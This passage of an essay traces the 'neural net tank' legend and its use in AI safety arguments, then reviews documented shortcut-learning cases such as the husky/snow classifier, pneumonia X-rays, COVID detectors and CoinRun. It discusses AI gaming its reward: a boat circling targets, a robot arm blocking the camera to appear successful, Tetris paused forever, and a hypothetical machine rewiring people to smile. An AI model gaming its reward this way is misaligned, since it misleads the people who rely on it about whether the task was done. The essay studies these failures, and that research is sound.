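Yudkowsky was attacking a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in a computer graphics journal, Hibbard suggested first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalized when they were not.

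In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if the recognizer also accepted a tiny picture of a smiley-face. A machine with enough power might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley-faces. He told the tank story to show that trained networks make this kind of mistake.

Yudkowsky's version matches Fraser's web essay, which the chapter cites, including the 200 photographs, the tanks photographed on cloudy days and the Pentagon's own test. He tells the story as fact in the main text of the chapter and says only in a footnote that it may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. In "Magical Categories", an essay from the same year, he put the caveat in the main text, calling the story a parable that "might or might not be fact".

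### From tanks to smiles

The essay's argument begins with Mitchell's point about the need for inductive bias, on a bigger scale. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining ways. With images of only 2 by 2 pixels, there are 16 images and 65,536 ways to sort them. After ten labels, 64 ways still fit. For each of the six unlabelled images, half of them sort it into "yes" and half into "no".

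Several concepts can fit the same training data. Yudkowsky imagined a training set in which smiles are positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are negative ones. Later the machine encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley-faces. One concept that fits the training set excludes the molecular smiley-faces and another includes them, so whether the machine classifies them as positive depends on how it generalizes.

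The labels also don't determine which concept is correct, because that depends on what people want the concept for. Someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Hibbard would reject a molecular smiley-face because he doesn't want a galaxy full of them, but that preference would not affect how he labeled ordinary photographs. Yudkowsky made the same point about Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support led to a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

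The last step depends on the machine's power. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it can manufacture anything, it can also produce things its builders never labelled. The distribution shift then comes from the machine's own actions, whereas the network in the tank story doesn't affect which photographs the Pentagon takes.

High accuracy may not help at that point. Suppose the recognizer gives a smiling person a score of 1 and a tiny figure only 0.001, and the material in one person would make a million figures. A machine that adds up the scores would get 1 from the person and 1,000 from the figures. If only scores above 0.5 counted, these figures would add nothing, but the machine would still gain by searching for another small object that scored above 0.5.

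Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, attributed the tendency towards such extremes to dimensions that the goal leaves out. Nearly all the happy-looking, human-shaped objects in anyone's experience are about two metres tall and matter morally. If the goal is to have as many of these objects as possible, regardless of size or moral worth, the best strategy is to make them small and from few resources, since that allows more of them.

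Yudkowsky thought that even with a perfect smile recognizer, a superintelligent machine rewarded for producing smiles would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The machine would have learned the concept its builders intended, but they would have chosen the wrong thing to reward. The tank story does not illustrate this second problem, because the army did want to detect tanks.

### Hibbard's objections

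The two men argued by email after Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006. Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, so their failure was irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and that one could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard answered that specific examples did not demonstrate a general problem.

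They were both partly right. The counting argument applies to any learning algorithm, but it shows only that a wrong concept can fit the examples. A story about one network can't show that learners usually end up with a wrong concept.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) raised the better-known objection that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn that difference. However, this depends on someone thinking to include smiley-faces among the negative examples.

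The alleged contradiction also depends on how the machine is built. If the recognizer is a fixed component that supplies the reward, it can reward the machine for making a smiley-face even when the rest of the machine correctly predicts that people don't regard one as a happy person. Soares compared this to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction and go on using contraception. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would be better than a human at such distinctions. That may be true, but testing the recognizer on human faces would not show how well it handles objects that nobody had thought to include in the test.

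A commenter on "Magical Categories" suggested that the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions might be the key to intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to confuse happiness with its outward signs. Modern networks do learn much richer models of faces than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind, which is a good reason to doubt that advanced systems would mistake smiley-faces for happiness. But that doesn't settle whether training would tie the reward to the concept of happiness or to a cue correlated with it.

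In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different mistake. His machine would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim but considered it moot. Soares wrote in a footnote that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw, which blurs the distinction between the mistake Hibbard conceded and the claim he rejected.

### What Dreyfus wanted from the same story

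Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had started from nearly the same premise in 1992. As quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, they observed that "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests have more than one answer. After 2, 4, 8, for example, the next number could be 16 if each number doubles, or 14 if the steps grow by two. Most people give the expected answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that gives a different answer hasn't necessarily failed to generalize, since it may have been using a different definition.

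They therefore concluded that a network needs a humanlike brain and upbringing to generalize as people do, and they took the story as evidence of how hard it would be to make a machine intelligent at all. Yudkowsky, by contrast, assumed that a machine could become extremely capable without sharing human categories, so he found the same mistake frightening.

The Dreyfuses' conclusion is much stronger than the story supports. A more varied set of photographs might have been enough to fix the tank network, and networks without a human body or upbringing now recognize objects in photographs very well. The Dreyfuses' claim is more plausible for concepts such as a good life, whose boundaries do depend on human interests, and Yudkowsky's view on such concepts is fairly close to theirs.

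### Later citations

By October 2011, a discussion called *Machine learning and unintended consequences* was under way on LessWrong, a site for debating reasoning and AI risk. The opening post quoted Yudkowsky's version of the tank story and asked whether this kind of problem had ever caused serious damage. The answers included a face-tracking camera that worked poorly for some people, spam filters that hid important emails, and a dog that learned to crash into a wall when its owner tried to teach it to roll over. Someone suggested American drone strikes on weddings, but others replied that drones did not choose their own targets.

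The commenters offered little, though a few people on one website are a weak test of how much damage had occurred. The ovarian cancer blood test would have been a better answer, and its critics had been publishing for years. The discussion was more useful for tracing the tank story's history. It led to Kaufman's post about the sources, and Yudkowsky later added Fredkin's email to the discussion.

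The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, continued to use the story in technical papers. Soares called it a "classic parable" and cited the Dreyfuses' article. In the article the tanks were photographed in sunshine, but Soares described them under cloudy skies, as Fraser and Yudkowsky had.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cited the same article for a story that the article doesn't contain, about a network meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In this version, the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. Those details match a 2000 programming tutorial by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat, which Yudkowsky had cited in his chapter. Both MIRI papers therefore cite an academic source for the story but tell versions that seem to come from the web.

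Taylor and colleagues drew a useful research problem from the story, inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted a classifier that could detect that its training data had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query its users about them. One approach is active learning, in which the program keeps every rule that fits its examples and requests labels for cases that the rules classify differently.

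In the earlier example with four kinds of photograph, four rules fit the training set. Asking about a bright photograph with a tank outline eliminates two of them, and asking about a dark one without an outline leaves only the right rule. Choosing these questions is easy because someone has already reduced each photograph to two features. A program that considered only brightness would ask about shades of grey instead. Soares worried that a system learning human values might ask about wind for its first week and elevation for its second, and that its programmers might lose interest before it asked whether people need brains.

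MIRI also made the argument without tanks. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* starts from a training set that labels happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels might favour human-shaped things that only look happy, so the system might build cheap animatronic figures. This example is hypothetical, like the smiley-faces, and readers can't mistake it for a report of something that happened.

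### An incident with no event

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, lists the story as Incident 29. Its entry, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but names the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. The entry gives the date as 20 September 2011 and marks it as not estimated, though no known version of the story puts the event in 2011. Branwen's collection quotes a comment from the same date, in which Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal".

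The AI Incident Database's entry on the tank story, Incident 29, has three reports attached. One is Branwen's essay arguing that the event probably never happened, another concerns a talk about a spaceflight simulation, and the third is the database's own log of downgraded entries. That log (AI Incident Database, 2022) mentions Incident 29 as a candidate for removal because the story might be apocryphal, but it was still listed in 2026. An automatic classifier had also filed it under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", so any count of the entries in that category will include this possibly apocryphal story.

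### Branwen's case against retelling it

Branwen thinks people should stop using the story even as an illustration. It doesn't tell listeners how common or serious dataset bias is, and researchers developing diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. He also fears that it makes people complacent. The network in the story is a toy whose mistake is funny and easy to understand once someone compares the photographs, whereas modern networks work well enough to be widely used and can fail in ways that nobody can explain.

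He also doubts that a modern network would make this exact mistake. Programs often standardize the brightness of images before training and add copies that are randomly lighter or darker. Convolutional networks tend to pick up edges and shapes. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images, then adjust it for the new task. They can also map which parts of a picture influenced the answer, and they would be alarmed if the tank were not among them.

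These precautions vary in strength. Suppose one picture has pixels of 50, 60 and 70, and another has 90, 100 and 110. Subtracting each picture's own average turns both into −10, 0 and 10, which removes the difference in brightness. Subtracting the average of the whole collection, 80, leaves that difference unchanged. Randomly lightening and darkening the pictures is more reliable, but neither method removes shadows, the cue in the Dreyfuses' version. A network that detects edges might detect shadows quite easily.

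Branwen cites the developers of a visualization tool, who had quoted Yudkowsky's story as a motivation. They found that covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not impair a standard network's recognition of the tank, but covering the treads did. That network had learned from a huge collection of ordinary images, so the test is weak evidence about a network trained only on pictures of tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine.

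His own list of real cases includes a close relative of the tank story. Tom Dietterich's laboratory photographed insects in alcohol one class at a time, and a classifier learned to recognize the bubbles, which differed from day to day. A map of the influential parts of the image exposed the mistake. The case supports Branwen's confidence in diagnostics more than his view that the failure is unlikely. (Taylor and colleagues tell it in a footnote, with microscope slides instead of vials, so even a true story had started to change.)

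On the wider problem of dataset bias, Branwen points out that classifiers in Torralba and Efros's experiment never fell to near zero on an unfamiliar dataset. But zero is the wrong comparison, because a random ordering also scores above zero. The car classifier trained on Caltech-101 did little better than a random ordering on SUN09, though classifiers did better on most other pairs of datasets.

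More fundamentally, Branwen objects that the story directs attention to the wrong danger. He argues that dataset bias tends to limit itself, because a system in use makes visible errors that become new training examples, but the harm from a wrong objective grows as the system improves. In one of his examples, a program learning to race a boat received points for hitting targets along the course. It went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race, and more data would only have made it better at circling.

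In Hibbard's scheme, however, the two dangers are connected. The happiness recognizer's output becomes the objective for the next machine, so if dataset bias has taught the recognizer an unintended cue, the next machine has the wrong objective. In a small example from Branwen's list, a simulated robot arm received its reward from a network that predicted human judgements, and it learned to place itself between the camera and its target so that it only appeared to have reached the target.

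### Capable systems with the wrong goal

In the early 2020s, AI safety researchers began using the term goal misgeneralization for a failure that falls between Branwen's two categories. It occurs when a trained system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for, because the two coincided during training.

Suppose a drone learns in simulation to fly through a forest to a tank that is always in the only sunlit clearing. In a new forest where the tank is in the shade, the drone could fail in three ways.

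| Failure | What training rewarded | What the drone does in the new forest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Reaching the tank | Hits a tree |
| Misspecified objective | Reaching the sunlit clearing | Flies skilfully to the empty clearing |
| Goal misgeneralization | Reaching the tank | Flies skilfully to the empty clearing |

The last two produce the same behavior but need different remedies. If the reward was for reaching sunlight, training in more forests would reinforce the mistake. If the reward was for reaching the tank, training in a few forests with the tank in the shade would penalize going to the sunlight instead. To that extent, goal misgeneralization is a problem of unrepresentative data, and Branwen is right that better data can fix it.

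His argument that such problems limit themselves is weaker here, because it holds only if someone notices the error, survives it and retrains the system. Someone can check the label when a classifier mistakes clouds for tanks, but an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong thing may do a lot of damage before anyone checks. Greater capability makes this failure worse, as it does with a wrong objective, and the agent's skill can make the behaviour look intended.

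Researchers have since produced goal misgeneralization in experiments with trained agents. Calling the cue a "goal" is partly a convenience, since the drone may have learned only to steer towards light. But the description is useful if it predicts where the drone will fly when light and tanks are in different places.

### Does the argument need the story?

The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is mathematical, and it would hold even if no network had ever made such a mistake. But the same count of possible concepts applies to networks that recognize new faces correctly, so this step alone can't show which learners will generalize as people want. How a real learner generalizes depends on its inductive bias, which researchers can discover only by testing it.

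If true, the tank story would show that one network learned the wrong concept and still passed a held-out test. Pomerleau's driving network, which relied on roadside grass, is better evidence for the same point. Yudkowsky could have used it instead without weakening his argument.

The conclusion is alarming because it assumes that a powerful machine would seek out cases its builders had never labelled, and that they would be unable to correct it. No version of the tank story, true or false, is evidence for or against either assumption. In the story, the Pentagon tested the network on new photographs, saw that it did not work, and handed it back.

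## Documented cases that replaced the story

Since about 2016, writers warning about unintended cues have had several published cases to cite, with named researchers and data that others can check. The quality of the evidence varies, and people often describe one of the most popular cases incorrectly.

### The wolf, the husky and the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the popular version of the story, a neural network meant to tell them apart turned out to be detecting snow. The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the early layers of a network that Google had already trained, then fitted a logistic regression to the output. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever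 there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method LIME, which divides a picture into patches, hides some at random, and uses the changes in a classifier's output to estimate how much each patch matters. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which patches mattered, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

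This is fairly good evidence that explanations help people notice an obvious cue, although seeing the same two mistakes a second time may also have helped. It isn't evidence that people build classifiers with this flaw by accident, because the flaw was deliberate. But people retell it as an accident, and researchers have encouraged this by leaving out that fact. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) cites the snow classifier without mentioning that it was deliberate, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also groups it with real accidents.

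The husky paper contains a better example. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using an old collection of internet discussions. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but headers and authors' names, which nobody had planted as cues, revealed many of the answers. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They then removed many of the misleading words and trained it again. Its held-out accuracy fell to 88.6%, but its accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

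### Bubbles in the alcohol

The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich has described a real accident from his own laboratory, in which an insect classifier relied on bubbles. In his account, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he had hired students to photograph specimens from 54 classes of insect. The specimen vials were in boxes sorted by class, and the students worked through one box at a time. Guessing would have been right about 2% of the time, and Dietterich found the classifier "surprisingly good" until a saliency map, which shows the influential pixels, revealed that it was ignoring the insects.

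Dietterich ran the project and was admitting an embarrassing mistake, so his account is much more credible than any version of the tank story. But he gives no accuracy figures, and he doesn't mention rephotographing the insects without bubbles to see whether the classifier failed. His advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". The same advice would have helped the laboratory behind the ovarian cancer blood test.

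In some other popular examples, it is unclear whether relying on the cue was a mistake. Journalists reported that a skin cancer classifier treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Branwen points out that the journalists don't explain how the researchers discovered this or what they did about it. He also notes that the ruler may remain a useful sign as long as dermatologists keep measuring. That is a fair point about a classifier used in clinics, but a ruler would mean much less in a photograph taken at home.

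### A copyright mark on the horses

The photographs in the 2007 PASCAL challenge came from Flickr, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark at the bottom, usually on the left. The organizers and contestants overlooked the mark for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on these photographs. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarizes the local patterns in an image as a long list of numbers and passes the list to a support vector machine. The second was a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and then on PASCAL. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.5 and 81.6. Only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright mark, so this well-known case is not about a neural network.

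They found the cue by working backwards from each classifier's output *f*(*x*) and dividing it among the pixels, so that the shares *R*ₚ add up to the output:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

If the output for "horse" were 2 and the copyright mark's pixels accounted for 1.5 of it, the mark's share would be three quarters. On some photographs, the largest shares of the Fisher vector classifier's output went to the corner with the mark, while the largest shares of the network's output went to the horse and rider.

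An output can be divided up in more than one way, so such a map can only suggest an explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this one by editing the photographs. When they removed the mark from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it "horse". Only the mark had changed, which is strong evidence that it caused the Fisher vector classifier's labels.

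The mark can't explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. Many of these came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles. It also recognized boats mainly by the water and labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

The network also relied on an unintended cue, the padding around the photographs. It accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled out the photographs by repeating the pixels along the edges. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually smooth blue sky, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Like the smear in Pomerleau's road images, the cue came from the builders' own way of filling a gap. Lapuschkin's team missed it when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only with a program that groups similar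 maps.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. People often cite the study for a drop in AUC from 0.931 at hospitals that supplied training data to 0.815 at a new one, but the full results are more complicated. All results are for patients held out from training.

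| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately. Much of the higher score came from identifying which hospital an image was from, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Zech and colleagues scored 0.861 with a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient.

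A short calculation explains this figure. Let *a* be the share of the pneumonia X-rays that came from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of the other X-rays that did. If pairs from the same hospital count as coin tosses, then

AUC = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

With the rates above, *a* is about 92% and *b* about 20%, which gives 0.86.

Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One cue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

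This showed that the cue was available. To find out whether networks trained to detect pneumonia used it, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
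|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, which is strong evidence that they were using the hospital to make their predictions. The evidence that this lowered their scores in Indiana is weaker. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each score there is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

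In the first table, the network trained on data from both hospitals has the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data did not make it worse there. The danger was that a hospital buying it would expect a score of 0.931 and get something closer to 0.8.

Zech and colleagues also warned about a cue that external validation would probably miss. A network trained to detect a collapsed lung may instead detect the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use such tubes, so the network could pass tests at new hospitals but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The asthma pattern in the Pittsburgh pneumonia records also reflected the effects of treatment.

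### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from two collections of X-rays, one of patients with COVID-19 and the other of patients without it. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they would learn. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from published papers and websites, and their 112,120 images of patients without COVID-19 came from NIH.

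The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on held-out images and poorly on the first dataset, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The original networks still did worse on the Spanish X-rays when DeGrave and colleagues counted only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the drop was not just due to Spanish patients whose lungs looked normal.

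Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to alter X-rays so that images from one class resembled the other. To make an X-ray resemble a COVID-19 case, these networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. They also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the edges of the image.

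For a more direct test, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and one without COVID-19. A marker typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the other images lowered them. Any edit might change a network's prediction, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect, which is good evidence that the networks were using them.

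DeGrave and colleagues inferred that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance had disappeared on the new X-rays, and some of the rest could have come from cues that both datasets shared, such as how the patient was positioned. Their experiments showed that the networks used both the lungs and irrelevant cues, but did not measure how much each contributed to the remaining half.

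A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), looked for such cues in the data itself, using networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each distinguished the COVID-19 images in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those three came from the Spanish project that had supplied DeGrave's positive cases. The two studies' findings are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative cases from a different collection, and sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible cues.

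### The agent that ran past the coin

Unintended cues can affect agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error, as well as classifiers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

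In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, because the coin often lay on its route. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent may have run to the end because it had learned to move right or because it had learned to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so "move right" is the better description. The critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different cue from the same training. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the coin made no significant difference to them.

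Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found another remedy. If the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. A little variety was not enough in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. As they widened the area where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

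The standard version of CoinRun already puts the coin at the end, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to add this cue. They did design the ambiguity in other experiments. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training on only yellow lines does not distinguish a goal based on colour from one based on shape, so the choice is wrong only relative to what the designers intended.

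### One name for many failures

Geirhos and colleagues brought many such cases together in 2020 under the name shortcut learning. They mention the tank story only as "the tank legend", in a list of older terms for related problems that also includes dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They don't use it as evidence, and they cite Branwen's essay, which makes the case against the story.

The documented cases cover much more than photographs. One network recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. Another labelled a picture of a cat as an elephant after researchers gave the cat an elephant's skin texture. The language model BERT could choose the right argument more often than chance based only on the presence of the word "not". A hiring tool at Amazon favored men, and when the company removed applicants' names, the tool inferred their sex from details such as the names of women's colleges.

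The sources for these examples vary in quality. Most are research papers, but the one for Amazon's tool is a news report. In an example from animal research, rats seemed to see colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. That example comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, which the scientist confirmed by email in 2019. This source is similar in quality to Dietterich's account, and Geirhos and colleagues disclose it.

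Grouping the cases encourages researchers in different fields to run the same kinds of test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend trying simple baselines that can't use the intended feature, as Pinto's group had done with its V1 model, and testing on data that differ systematically from the training set. They also argue that researchers should not credit a network with understanding if a shortcut would explain its score.

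The category of shortcut learning may be too broad, though. Geirhos and colleagues include a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. A shortcut is supposed to fail in new situations, but this strategy would work just as well in a new game. The fault was in the objective the program was given.

Geirhos and colleagues' claim that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution" is also too strong. The copyright mark on the horse photographs was presumably an easy cue, but Lapuschkin's network did not use it. They could reply that ease depends on a network's design and earlier training, and that this network had already learned what horses look like. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test in advance.

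Some researchers still prefer the older name, Clever Hans behaviour. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* noted that papers on this behaviour seldom define it formally, and treated it as the same thing as using a shortcut.

### Do larger models rely less on such cues?

Unintended cues were still a problem in medical imaging in March 2025, when *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why a review early in the pandemic had found so few clinically usable models. It added that the problem was not limited to COVID-19 or to certain types of network, and that more data did not necessarily help. It proposed a program that summarizes a large image collection and picks out images for a person to check before anyone trains a model on the collection.

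Training on data from many laboratories did not prevent such problems in robots either. Xing's networks were all trained this way, and some still moved the robot toward the Coke can.

Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that scale would solve the problem. BERT, for example, had learned from a great deal of ordinary text, but its performance on a test about arguments fell to chance when researchers changed the test so that words like "not" no longer indicated the right answer. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, however, so its failure is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

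Branwen is more optimistic. He argues that a trick that works on only one category would do little to help a network trained on a thousand categories, with pictures from many photographers. He cites studies in which classifiers that scored higher on images like those they were trained on usually scored higher on new collections too, and others where very large networks adapted better to new tasks.

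The horse photographs fit his argument. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their network didn't rely on the copyright mark because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and a type of horse. But the Fisher vector classifier differed from the network in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broad training, let alone size.

The X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues had also been pretrained on ImageNet, and they still relied on which hospital an image came from or on the side markers. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, so pretraining on it may protect less against such shortcuts when the task is to detect lung disease. DeGrave's smaller models did no better, which suggests that size was not the cause, but this is weak evidence about much larger models.

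A model can also be more accurate on new data without relying less on a cue. Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time when the cue agrees with the label and 60% when it doesn't, while a large model is right 95% and 75% of the time. The large model is more accurate in both situations, but both models' accuracy falls by 20 points when the cue disagrees with the label. The studies that Branwen cites are therefore good evidence that larger models work better on unfamiliar images, but only indirect evidence that they depend less on unintended cues. A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, then add or remove one cue, such as the copyright mark, and compare how much their answers change.
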